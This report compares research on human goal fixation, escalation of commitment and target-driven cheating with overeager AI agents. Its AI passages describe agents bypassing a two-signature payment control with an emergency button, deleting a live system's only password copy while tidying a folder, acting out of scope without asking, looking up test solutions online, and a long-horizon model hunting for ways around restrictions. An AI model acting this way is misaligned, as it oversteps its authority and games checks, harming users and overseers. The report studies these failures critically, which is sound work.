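# Goal fixation, escalation of commitment and target pressure: what research on people says about overeager AI agents

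## What is being compared, and when stopping is rational

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools, such as a command line or a company's payment system, over many steps and with little or no human approval along the way. Agents sometimes keep working on a task when it no longer makes sense to continue, or break a rule to finish it. Organisational researchers have studied the same behaviour in people since the 1970s. The comparison raises the questions of how closely agents resemble people in this and whether the resemblance has a common cause.

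In the first of two invented cases, a clerk in a finance office has to pay a supplier by four o'clock. Company procedure requires two signatures on a payment of this size, but at twenty to four the payment screen shows only one, and the second signatory is on a flight. The clerk has spent most of the day on this invoice, correcting the bank details and chasing a purchase order, and it is the last item on her list. The screen has an "urgent release" button, which the procedure reserves for payroll failures. She presses it and tells herself that the signatory would have signed anyway.

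In another company, a manager gives the same job to an agent and goes into a meeting. The agent corrects the bank details, finds the purchase order, reads the procedure and reaches the same screen. It writes in its working notes that the payment needs two signatures, that the deadline is close and that the user wants the money sent today. Then it uses the urgent release. This case is invented, but *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a similar one, in which a payment lacked one of its two signatures. Both the clerk and the agent could have left the payment unsent and reported why.

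### The terms

Overeagerness is an agent's tendency to go beyond what its user asked for or allowed in order to complete a task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition for single actions. An action is overeager if the user's request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place on a predefined list of sensitive locations. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder. The agent deletes the scratch files, as the user wanted, but also deletes the only copy of a live system's passwords. A test of competence would pass this run because the folder is tidy.

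That example doesn't involve long effort. Overstepping and persisting too long are different faults. An agent can overstep on its first move, and it can also waste a night on a hopeless calculation without touching anything it shouldn't. Both faults occur together when an agent runs out of permitted options and keeps going.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures in work that users delegate to agents, lists 498 cases of action outside the intended scope and 276 in which the agent took a consequential step without asking, compared with 81 in which it asked needlessly. It calls failing to ask "under-escalation", where escalation means passing a question up to the user. In the research on people, the word has almost the opposite meaning, which is how this report uses it from here on.

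People often use words like "stubbornness" or "tunnel vision" for four different things. One is target pressure, the pull towards a specific, hard goal that somebody checks, whether or not a reward is attached. For the clerk, it comes from the four o'clock deadline and the manager who will look at five past four. It doesn't depend on having already worked on the task, so a colleague who picked up the file a minute ago would feel it too.

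Escalation of commitment does need a history, because it means putting more into a failing course of action due to one's earlier investment in it or responsibility for it. The investment is usually a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort already spent that can't be recovered. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), which looked for escalation in a language model, stresses that escalation persists even when new evidence shows the original decision to be flawed. The clerk's day of work on the invoice is a sunk cost. If she hands the file to a colleague at twenty to four, the colleague still faces the deadline but doesn't have that sunk cost as a motive to continue.

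Completion bias means putting more weight on finishing a task than its value warrants. The invoice is the last item on the list, and the clerk might not have pressed the button if it had been item three of fifteen. This bias is easy to mistake for escalation, because a nearly finished job has usually taken a lot of work already. Experimenters can separate the two only by varying the work already done and the work left independently.

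Goal fixation means holding to a chosen goal or plan after conditions have made it unwise. Suppose a clerk receives an email warning that a supplier's new bank account may be fraudulent, and she pays into it anyway. The term describes what she did but doesn't explain why. The cause could be target pressure, sunk cost, or the narrowing of attention that comes with hurry.

The clerk's thought that the signatory would have signed anyway is an example of moral disengagement, which is reasoning that makes a wrong act seem acceptable to the person doing it. An agent can write the same thing in its notes, but we can't tell from the note alone whether it helps cause the act, as the thought may for the clerk.

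### When another attempt is worth making

Persistence is often right, so calling it excessive requires a standard. The usual standard is that a further attempt is worth making only if its chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the value of the resources it would use. Resources already spent don't affect this calculation, but past failures do, because they are evidence about the chance of success.

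Suppose a task is solvable with probability 0.8. If it is solvable, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5; if it isn't, no attempt ever will. Success is worth 100 and an attempt costs 20. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the task is solvable after *n* failures:

P(solvable after *n* failures) = (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2)

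The numerator is the chance that the task is solvable and the worker has failed *n* times anyway. The denominator adds the 0.2 chance that the task was impossible from the start. Halving the result gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds. The odds that the task is solvable start at 4 to 1 and halve with every failure.

| Failures so far | Chance the task is solvable | Chance the next attempt succeeds | Expected value of the next attempt | Cost |
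|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 33 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 25 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 17 | 20 |

The worker should therefore stop after the third failure. The 60 spent by then does not affect the decision, so somebody who had made the same three attempts for free should stop at the same point.

Small departures from the rule reduce expected profit only slightly. A plan of at most three attempts has an expected profit of 30, and a plan of at most four has 29. Making a habit of continuing loses much more. A worker prepared to make ten attempts can expect a profit of about 8, and one prepared to make twelve can expect roughly nothing.

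Although the rule considers only the next attempt, later attempts can't make a poor one worthwhile in this example, because each failure lowers the chance of success and nothing raises it again. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on the mathematics of stopping, calls this the one-stage look-ahead rule. It proves the rule optimal for problems with a fixed last stage in which, once the rule calls for stopping, it would still do so at every later stage, whatever happened in between. The proof works backwards from the end. At the second-to-last stage, stopping beats making the one remaining attempt. Stopping at the stage before therefore beats anything that could follow, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier stage back to the present. The result extends to problems with no fixed end under some further conditions, which this example meets.

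In one of the chapter's examples, an editor should stop proofreading when the number of misprints another reading is expected to find, times the cost of leaving a misprint in, is no more than the cost of the reading. In one version of the problem, the right number of readings is known before the first one begins. The same is true of the task above, so the worker can decide at the outset to stop after three failures, when nothing has been spent and no deadline is near.

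Where failure raises the chance of success, the one-step rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose a signed form is certainly in one of six folders, the form is worth 100, and searching a folder costs 20. The first folder has a one-in-six chance of containing the form, worth about 17, so a clerk who looks only one step ahead would not start. But each empty folder raises the chance for the next, to one in five, then one in four, and eventually to certainty. A full search costs 70 on average and always succeeds, for an expected profit of 30. A clerk who has found nothing in five folders should open the sixth, even though a colleague might think she is continuing only because of the effort she has already spent.

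The number of attempts therefore shows little unless we also know what the worker believed. Even in the first example, a worker who started out 95 per cent sure that the task was solvable would be right to stop only after the fifth failure. That worker may have been overconfident at the start, but overconfidence is a different mistake from escalation.

Some economists go further and defend paying attention to sunk costs. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that in many situations it is rational to let past spending guide behaviour, because of the information it carries, its effect on reputation, or limits on money and time. A builder who abandons half-finished houses may not get hired again, and somebody who has spent most of a budget may no longer be able to afford the alternative. *Mnemonomics*, a theoretical economics paper, adds memory to these reasons. An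 investor who has forgotten the original forecast can infer from the amount already spent that the forecast must have been good. An agent on a very long task may be in a similar position once its early notes no longer fit into the text it can read at one time, though this is a guess and not part of the paper's argument.

All of these reasons change a chance, a value or a cost that still lies ahead, so they correct the rule's inputs and leave the rule itself intact. They also make it harder to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is biased, and the better experiments on people are designed to rule them out.

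Whether stopping is rational also depends on whose interests count. If the clerk's manager judges her on payments made on time, while the company bears any loss from the fraud that second signatures exist to prevent, she may be better off releasing the urgent payment. The conflict can be sharper for an agent. If its training rewarded completed tasks and did not penalise attempts, the cost term in the formula is zero, and any chance of success justifies another try by that measure, even when trying again makes no sense for the user.

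The rule ranks only attempts that the clerk is entitled to make, such as calling the signatory's deputy or asking the supplier for one more day. Someone else has the authority to waive a signature, so the rule does not authorize the urgent release even when the sum is positive.

### Two explanations

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict a very large body of mostly human-written text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. For a coding agent, the score might come from automatic tests on the finished program. Reward hacking is earning the score in a way the task's designer did not intend. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an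 example in which agents in a security test went looking online for the solutions.

The shared-incentive explanation holds that agents resemble people because both are rewarded for reaching goals that are checked. A sales quota and a suite of automatic tests both reward the result, largely regardless of how it was achieved. If that is the cause, the resemblance doesn't depend on the human writing in pretraining. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, while a model trained for long-running tasks often kept trying and looked for ways around the restriction. This change fits the explanation, but the newer model was also better at finding weaknesses, so part of the difference may be that it had more ways to carry on.

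The shared-data explanation is that agents resemble people because they learned from human writing, which is full of people who work through the night, bend a procedure to meet a deadline and explain afterwards why it was fine. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. If the assistant is based on a keen employee, it could also have the keen employee's faults. Barkett and colleagues start from a similar premise, that models trained on human-generated data may inherit human biases.

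The two accounts make different predictions.

| | Shared-incentive explanation | Shared-data explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Where in training the behaviour should appear | During reinforcement learning on checked tasks, growing as that training goes on | After pretraining, before any task has earned a score |
| Whether systems trained without human text should show it | Yes, if the scoring rewards it | No |
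| Whether factors that strengthen it in people should strengthen it in agents | Only those that affect the score or the chance of earning it | Yes, including those that make no difference to the score |

Each of these tests is a little less clear-cut than the table suggests. If post-training selects a character, as Marks and colleagues propose, the behaviour could grow during post-training even though it comes from human text. Comparing different kinds of post-training would be more informative. If the shared-incentive account is right, rewarding completed tasks should increase the behaviour, but training in a friendly tone, for example, should not.

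Systems that never saw human text provide evidence only about behaviour that needs no language, such as reward hacking, and not about moral disengagement. A program that learned a video game from its score alone can exploit a fault in the scoring indefinitely, but it can't excuse a missing signature by reasoning that the signatory would have signed.

The third prediction is the best suited to experiment. An experimenter could tell the agent in the payment case that it recommended this supplier itself last month. That information doesn't affect whether the payment goes through, so an agent shaped purely by scores should ignore it. People who feel responsible for a decision tend to defend it, so an agent that had absorbed their habits should use the urgent release more often. Failing to find this effect would be weaker evidence than finding it, because human writing also contains many warnings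 against the sunk-cost fallacy, and a model may have learned the advice along with the habit.

Similar behaviour in people and AI agents does not establish a shared cause. An agent may have learned the habit from human text, or its training may have rewarded the behaviour with higher scores. The resemblance alone doesn't show which, and both could be true, with human text supplying the habit and the scores strengthening it. A third possibility is that the agent is following its instructions. Many agents are told in writing to keep going until the job is done, and one that presses the button may simply have given that instruction more weight than the procedure. Experimenters who want to trace the behaviour to training have to keep the wording of the instruction the same throughout.

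## Laboratory experiments on hard targets and cheating

Managers set hard targets because targets usually work. In 1990 the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed nearly 400 studies of goal setting, which strongly supported the idea that people achieve more with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best. Those studies measured performance, while Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, also checked whether people reported their output truthfully.

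### The anagram experiment

The researchers gave 154 undergraduates seven letters at a time, with one minute to make as many English words as they could. They set the goal at nine words a round, which about a tenth of the results had reached in an earlier trial with 70 other people.

After two practice rounds, the three groups received different instructions. The first group was told only to do their best. The second had a goal of nine words in each round. People in both groups received a flat $10. The third group had the same goal as the second, but each person received an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills, with instructions to keep $2 for every round in which they met the goal and return the rest.

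After seven rounds, the participants marked their own work. They had Scrabble dictionaries, a reminder of the rules and at least 25 minutes. For each round, they ticked a box on a separate answer sheet to say whether they had made nine or more valid words. The experimenters left the room, the participants did not write their names on anything, and the workbooks and answer sheets went into separate sealed boxes.

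Cheating therefore looked undetectable, but the researchers had added a final round in which each person got a unique set of letters. Those letters appeared on both the workbook and the answer sheet, so the researchers could match the two without learning who had filled them in. They counted a false claim whenever somebody ticked "nine or more" for a round with fewer than nine valid words.

| | Do your best | Unpaid goal | Paid goal |
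|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Made at least one false claim | 6 (10.5%) | 10 (22.7%) | 16 (30.2%) |
| False claims in rounds with eight valid words | 4 of 27 (15%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |
| False claims in rounds with seven or fewer | 5 of 324 (1.5%) | 4 of 239 (1.7%) | 20 of 248 (8%) |

The last row is calculated by subtraction from the paper's other figures. Most people in every group were honest throughout. Goals increased the number of people who cheated, but the number of false claims per cheater did not differ by a statistically significant amount between groups.

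The evidence is stronger for the paid goal than for the unpaid one. The paper compares the unpaid goal with no goal and reports a p-value of 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the goal had no effect.) The test was one-sided, which means it counted only differences in the predicted direction. *The Dark Side of Goal Setting* (2002), an earlier version of the paper, reports the value as 0.096 and calls the result marginal. The paid and unpaid groups didn't differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment whether money adds to the goal's effect.

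The goals also did not clearly raise output. People averaged 5.5 valid words a round when told to do their best, 5.8 with an unpaid goal and 6.2 with a paid one, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Schweitzer and colleagues attribute this to the one-minute limit, which left little time for persistence to help.

The clearest result is that people tended to lie about near misses. Twenty-two people with goals lied about some of the rounds they missed and told the truth about others, averaging 7.5 words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds they reported honestly. Near misses account for almost all of the unpaid goal's effect. In rounds where they made seven words or fewer, people in that group made false claims about as rarely as people with no goal. In the paid group, some people also lied about rounds in which they had fallen well short. The counts are small,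 and a few determined cheats could have produced many of the false claims in the bottom right-hand cell.

Some of the false claims could be honest mistakes. Schweitzer and colleagues reasoned that careless people would sometimes understate their results too, but understatements were rare and no more common with goals than without. However, counting an invalid word can only inflate the score. Someone who writes nine words, one of which breaks the rules, may sincerely believe she has nine valid words. This mistake would also be most common among people exactly one valid word short of the goal. The do-your-best group could make it as well, so its rate of 15 per cent is the right comparison, but people aiming for nine may be more likely to write down a doubtful ninth word and count it as valid.

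### Paying by target, by the word or by rank

A later experiment dealt with this problem by having another participant mark the work first. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon ran the same anagram task with 158 business and economics students in Canada. The marker checked each workbook against a word list and a dictionary. The workbook's owner then got it back, could correct the marking, and reported a score for payment. The researchers called it an active over-claim when the owner counted a word that the marker had rightly rejected.

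All participants in this experiment were paid for performance, and only the pay scheme varied. Under the target scheme, they earned $3.60 for a round with nine or more words and nothing for any other round. Under the piece rate, they earned $0.40 per word, so nine words also paid $3.60. In the tournament, participants earned $3.60 if they matched or beat the 85th percentile of their session.

| | Piece rate | Target | Tournament |
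|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 52 | 56 | 50 |
| Valid words per person over seven rounds | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| Active over-claimed words per person | 1.3 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| People who actively over-claimed | 13 (25%) | 26 (46%) | 13 (26%) |

Output was about the same under all three schemes, but participants with a target produced roughly three times as many false words. The near-miss effect appeared again. The odds of a false claim fell by about 77 per cent for each extra word by which a participant missed the target, or by 85 per cent when the researchers counted only active cheating. Generous marking of a doubtful ninth word therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a participant might still have sincerely disagreed with the marker.

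Cadsby and colleagues explain the pattern with a short model. Let *B* be the bonus, *U(B)* its value to the worker, *c* the number of words by which the worker missed the target, and *G(c)* the guilt from inventing that many. The worker cheats if

U(B) > G(c)

The bonus is the same however large the lie, while guilt either stays the same or grows with each false word. Suppose the bonus is worth 10 units to someone who feels 4 units of guilt for each word she invents. She will lie when she is one or two words short, which brings 4 or 8 units of guilt, but not when she is three short, which brings 12. The piece rate spreads the same 10 units over nine words, so each false word gains her about 1.1 units and she never lies.

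People who find the first lie very hard and later ones easy would do the opposite, because a fixed bonus may be too small to tempt them, while a piece rate rewards every further word they invent. The participant who cheated most in the experiment worked under the piece rate and invented 38 words, nearly half of all the false words in that group. In the model, whether targets cause more cheating therefore depends on how guilt grows, and the experiment suggests that for most of these students it grew with the size of the lie.

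The comparison has two weaknesses. Each pay scheme had only one session, so anything peculiar to that session could look like an effect of the pay. And for a person with eight words, one false word was worth $3.60 under the target but $0.40 under the piece rate. This ninefold difference in money could explain the extra cheating without any additional psychological effect of the target. On the strictest measure, which counts only false claims that could affect pay, 41 per cent of people cheated under the target and 25 per cent under the piece rate, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

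### Why people cheat to reach a target

One proposed mechanism is that people feel a missed goal as a loss. It draws on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. In the 2002 paper, Schweitzer and colleagues treat the goal as the reference point. Somebody aiming for nine words therefore feels that eight is a failure, even though eight might please somebody who was just doing her best. This would explain why a goal with no money attached could still tempt people to lie.

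Schweitzer and colleagues also used prospect theory to predict the near-miss effect, reasoning that the last word before the goal should matter most. That argument fits the answer sheet poorly, because participants cheated by ticking a box that erased the whole shortfall, not by adding false words one at a time. If missing by one word feels like a loss of 2 and missing by four feels like a loss of 6, the person who missed by four gains more from a false tick. A sense of loss may create the temptation to cheat, but something else has to explain why people resist it when they are far from the goal.

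The 2004 paper proposes two possible explanations for this, that people feel guiltier about bigger lies and that a narrow miss is especially painful. Song, who co-wrote the Canadian study, favoured the second when she spoke to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, although her own paper's model relies on guilt. Neither experiment can separate the two, because being one word short is both the narrowest miss and the smallest lie. A fairer test would need a task in which fixing a narrow miss takes a serious violation, as it did for the clerk whose payment lacked one signature.

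Narrowed attention is a second possible explanation. *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?*, a W. P. Carey School of Business article on research by the management scholar David Welsh, argues that people who concentrate on a goal become less aware of the moral side of what they are doing. This explanation fits the anagram results poorly, because participants made their false claims after the task had ended, with plenty of time and the rules fresh in their minds. Attention may matter more while somebody is still working and could overlook a rule, but these experiments didn't test that.

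The envelopes offer better evidence for moral disengagement, or excuse-making. Anyone in the paid group could have ticked every box honestly and still kept all 14 dollars. Only one person took money that the answer sheet didn't support, and took just one dollar. The others who took unearned money first claimed to have earned it. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that the false claim helped people justify taking the money. Cadsby and colleagues add that someone who works hard and narrowly misses a bonus may see the scheme as unfair and use this as an excuse.

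Welsh, Baer and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated to disengage*, studied the excuse-making directly. Drawing on three laboratory and field studies, they argue that high goals lead people to reason their way around moral objections, and so to behave unethically. They add that the strength of the link depends on how committed people are to the goal. Schweitzer and colleagues had measured commitment before the first scored round and found no difference between people who later cheated and people who didn't, so its role remains unsettled.

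The last candidate is depleted self-control, the idea that effort uses up a limited capacity to resist temptation. In *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, Welsh and Ordóñez (2014) gave participants high, low, increasing, decreasing or do-your-best goals over several rounds. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* reports that 159 undergraduates worked for money in the study and that high goals led more of them to cheat. Welsh and Ordóñez found that depletion statistically accounted for part of the link between goals and cheating, and that the size of that part depended on the number of consecutive goals.

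However, the experimenters varied the goals, not the depletion. People who feel worn out by a hard goal may also feel frustrated or unfairly treated, and a statistical link can't show which of these feelings led them to cheat. Depletion itself is also in doubt, because psychologists who repeated standard depletion experiments across many laboratories found effects close to zero.

Depletion can't explain the near-miss effect either. In the anagram experiment, each person filled in all seven boxes in one sitting, equally tired throughout, and still lied mainly about the rounds where they had come close to the target. Tiredness may still raise the overall level of cheating.

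### How far the results reach

In *What Causes Unethical Behavior?* (2017), Belle and Cantarelli pooled 137 experiments from 73 articles. They concluded that challenging performance goals increase unethical behaviour, as do time pressure, loss aversion and self-justification. Their results on depletion were mixed.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. In the anagram experiment, the share of people who cheated was 20 percentage points higher with a paid goal than with no goal, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the counts, of 5 to 34 points. With an unpaid goal, the gap was 12 points, and the interval runs from slightly below zero to 27. In the Canadian experiment, cheating was 21 points higher under the target than under the piece rate, with an interval of 4 to 39. These intervals are wide enough to include both a modest effect and a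 very large one.

Research on students' own goals has more mixed results. Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating the Associations Between Achievement Goals and Academic Dishonesty*, combined 33 studies with 19,787 participants. Students who cared about mastering the subject cheated less. Students who cared about looking competent or beating others cheated more when researchers observed their behaviour, and were more likely to say they intended to cheat. They didn't report more past cheating, perhaps because people who want to look good are less willing to admit to it. These mixed results don't contradict the anagram experiments, because most of the studies were correlational and a student's general outlook differs from a target set by someone else.

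Features of pay other than targets can also increase cheating. In *Cheating in the workplace*, Vlassopoulos, Prowse and Gill gave people an online task and found that random bonuses increased cheating but not productivity. Random bonuses have no threshold that people can narrowly miss. In the Canadian experiment, a quarter of the people on a piece rate also cheated. To isolate the effect of target pressure, experimenters therefore need a comparison group with similar pay and no threshold.

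In these small-stakes experiments on students, random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between people explain the results, and the researchers could count every lie, which an employer rarely can. But the largest sum at stake in a round was $3.60, the participants had no prospect of punishment, and the money came out of a research budget. We can't infer from this how many employees would lie when they could lose their jobs, or how many would harm somebody they know. Fewer people cheated in the tournament, where cheating took a bonus from a fellow student. They may have been reluctant to harm another student, but they also couldn't know how many words they needed to invent, which may have put them off instead.

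Some of the missing evidence comes from real workplaces. *Incentives, distortions and peers* reports a field experiment in which commission pay nearly doubled rule-breaking among workers, and the rule-breaking spread to their colleagues. Commission is closer to a piece rate than to a target, so this result supports a general link between pay and misconduct more than it supports a special effect of thresholds. At Wells Fargo, an American bank, staff under pressure from sales targets opened accounts without customers' consent. Cases like this involve higher stakes but have no control group.

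Both anagram experiments also measured only one kind of misconduct, a false report after the work was over. The clerk who uses the urgent release instead breaks a rule to actually finish the job. An AI agent can do either, so researchers who give agents performance targets have to record false reports and broken rules separately.

The 2002 paper also includes a survey of what people expect, in which 889 respondents compared pairs of fictional characters in eight scenarios. When two salespeople had missed a goal they would have been paid for reaching, 62 per cent of respondents thought the one who had come closer was more likely to lie to a customer, and 2 per cent chose the other. Although the survey didn't measure how salespeople behave, it suggests that the link between near misses and lying is common knowledge, which a language model could absorb from human writing.

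### Remedies

One option is to replace outcome goals with learning goals. An outcome goal is a set result, such as paying every invoice by four o'clock. A learning goal is to gain knowledge or find a better method, such as three ways to get invoices signed earlier in the day. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019) compared the two in laboratory and field studies in *Reconceptualizing goal setting’s dark side*. They found that learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance, and that harder outcome goals increased unethical behaviour. The findings on mastery-minded students are consistent with this, although they are mostly correlational. Learning goals don't remove the need for results on time, such as paying a supplier today.

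Removing the threshold is another option. In the Canadian experiment, the piece rate had about half as many active cheats as the target and no significant loss of output, although one person on the piece rate invented 38 words. Cadsby and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors look hardest at unusually high claims under a piece rate. Nobody has a reason to claim much more than the target when pay depends on reaching it, so random checks on people who say they reached it would probably work better in that case. The experiment included no audits, so it did not test this advice, and the researchers warn that an audit might partly replace guilt as a reason to be honest.

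Belle and Cantarelli found that monitoring reduces unethical behaviour across the experiments they pooled. Schweitzer and colleagues advise managers to be especially watchful when an employee is close to a goal or a deadline. This advice follows from the near-miss effect, but they didn't test it in their experiment. After Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues published "Goals Gone Wild" in 2009, a heated argument developed over whether managers should also set fewer goals.

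The evidence for appeals to conscience is weaker. Belle and Cantarelli listed moral reminders among the things that reduce cheating. A year later, the University of Amsterdam's *Do moral reminders really reduce cheating?* (2018) reported that a large replication had failed to reproduce the 2008 experiment behind much of that belief. The failure is also a reason to be cautious about the other pooled findings, including the one on challenging goals, because a meta-analysis is only as reliable as the experiments in it. Welsh says that codes of ethics have no effect unless somebody constantly enforces them.

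## Experiments on sunk costs and escalating commitment

The people in the anagram experiments started each round afresh, with no earlier decision to defend or money to recover. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) studied people who had both. He asked 240 business students to play executives in a company whose last big investment had turned out either well or badly.

### Staw's investment experiment

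*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) uses Staw's original materials and describes the procedure. Participants read about a struggling company with two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, and saw ten years of sales and profit figures for each. The company had an extra $10 million for research and development, and each participant had to give all of it to one division.

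The second part of the case was set five years later. Some participants learned that the division chosen earlier was back in profit while the other was losing even more money, and the rest learned the reverse. The company now had another $20 million, which participants could split between the divisions in any proportion. About half of the students made both decisions. The others made only the second, after somebody else had made the first. This let Staw compare people who were responsible for a failure with people who had inherited one.

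Students who had made the first decision gave their division 64.8 per cent of the new money (about $13 million) when the division was doing badly and 46.0 per cent (about $9.2 million) when it was doing well. This difference was smaller among students who had not made the first decision.

The comparison between the two groups of students matters most, because everyone with a failing division saw the same kind of figures. If the students who had chosen that division gave it more money, the figures alone can't explain why. Greater faith in a division they had found reasons to pick probably doesn't explain it either, because that faith should have helped successful divisions too, and these students gave successful divisions less than half of the money.

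It is harder to say whether anybody made a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the case didn't include enough information to work out which division would earn more from the next dollar, so a participant could justify funding either. Research money might do the most good in a division that is losing ground.

Later attempts to repeat the result have mostly been disappointing. Armstrong and colleagues changed the subject of the decision to advertising or product design and made all 365 participants responsible for the first choice. Averaged over seven comparisons, participants put 54.1 per cent of the new money into their original choice after bad news and 55.2 per cent after good news (the second average is calculated from the paper's figures). An earlier replication by Singer and Singer kept the research budget and the failing division, and its 96 participants reinvested 46 per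 cent, far below the 64.8 per cent in Staw's experiment. Neither set of experiments included people who had inherited the decision, so they tested the effect of bad news, not of responsibility. Armstrong and colleagues accept that other researchers had reproduced the responsibility effect, for example in decisions about personnel.

More recent evidence is also mixed. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising project. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists that failed replication and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support. Staw's design, which Barkett and colleagues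 also ran on a language model, is therefore a less reliable benchmark than its fame suggests.

### Theatre tickets and an unfinished aircraft

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether money already spent affects people even when no decision has failed. The first 60 people to ask for a season ticket at the Ohio University Theater were randomly assigned to pay the normal price of $15 or to get a discount of $2 or $7, which the seller described as a promotion. Because they had all already said they wanted a ticket, the groups should have been equally keen on theatre. The researchers excluded six people who were buying as couples, then used colour-coded ticket stubs to count how often each group came.

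| | Full price | $2 off | $7 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Tickets used per person, first five plays | 4.11 | 3.32 | 3.29 |
| Tickets used per person, last five plays | 2.28 | 1.84 | 2.18 |

People who had paid the full price used about 0.8 more tickets in the first half of the season. In the second half, the differences were not statistically significant.

The evidence from this experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. Both comparisons for the first half of the season used one-sided tests and only just reached significance. Two-sided tests would not have reached the usual threshold. Over the whole season, the effect of price was not significant. A $7 discount left a much smaller sunk cost than a $2 discount but lowered attendance no more, perhaps because any discount makes a ticket feel cheap.

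The aircraft experiment produced a far larger effect, but the decisions were hypothetical. Participants imagined running a company that had spent 90 per cent of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar can't detect when a rival launched a faster and more economical one. They decided whether to spend the rest of the money to finish the plane. Other participants decided whether to start such a plane from nothing, and two further groups made these decisions for a company called Acme instead of their own.

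| Situation | Money still needed | Said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Your plane, 90 per cent finished | $1 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Your plane, not started | $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Your plane, not started | $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Acme's plane, 90 per cent finished | $1 million | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Acme's plane, not started | $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

Arkes and Blumer added the $10 million version because respondents might have expected a $1 million plane to be shoddy. But no version offers an unstarted plane of the same quality as the unfinished one for the same $1 million. In the first row, $1 million buys a $10 million plane. In the second it buys a $1 million plane, and in the third a $10 million plane costs the full $10 million. A respondent who ignored past spending could still find the first offer the best of the three. The unfinished plane is also nearly complete,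 which can attract people regardless of how much has already been spent.

People with the sunk cost estimated a 41 per cent chance, on average, that the finished plane would make money, compared with 34 per cent among people without the sunk cost. Arkes and Blumer call the higher estimate inflated. They don't know whether the higher estimate led people to continue or followed from their decision to continue.

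Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions has become a textbook example. You have bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, then discover that they fall on the same weekend. You expect to enjoy Wisconsin more, but 33 of 61 people chose Michigan. To test whether the effect weakens when people's own money isn't at stake, Arkes and Blumer later used a version in which a radio station offers you either trip free, and 44 of 86 people still chose Michigan. The share did not differ significantly between the two versions, but people had been less willing to finish Acme's plane than their own, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion. People may assume that a $100 trip must be better, whatever the question tells them, in which case the original answers are weak evidence of a sunk cost effect.

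A question about frozen dinners avoids this problem. It asks people to imagine buying one dinner for $3, then an identical one for a guest for $5 because the sale has ended. The guest cancels, both dinners are cooked, and they can eat only one. Most people had no preference, but of those who did, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 one. Since the meals are identical, only the price already paid can explain that difference.

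### How large the effect is

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 100 results and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.63). With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person with a high sunk cost would lean further towards continuing than a randomly chosen person with a low or zero sunk cost about 64 per cent of the time.

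They separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more money into a project. The average was 0.58 for the first kind and 0.44 for the second, but the difference was not significant.

The size of the effect varies widely. In project decisions, even after the researchers allowed for features such as participants' age and study type, the true effect had a standard deviation of about 0.8 between studies. That is nearly twice the average effect, so in some settings the effect is probably absent or even reversed. Roth and colleagues mention a large field experiment in Zambia in which Ashraf and colleagues sold a water purifier to households at different prices. The price households paid didn't affect how much they used it. Participants in Negrini, Riedl and Wibral's *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (2020), who made an initial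 investment and then chose whether to continue, didn't show the standard bias either.

For things people had already paid for, the sunk-cost effect was weaker when more time had passed since the payment, as it was in the second half of the theatre season, but for projects it was stronger after a long delay. Knowledge of economics made no significant difference in either kind of decision.

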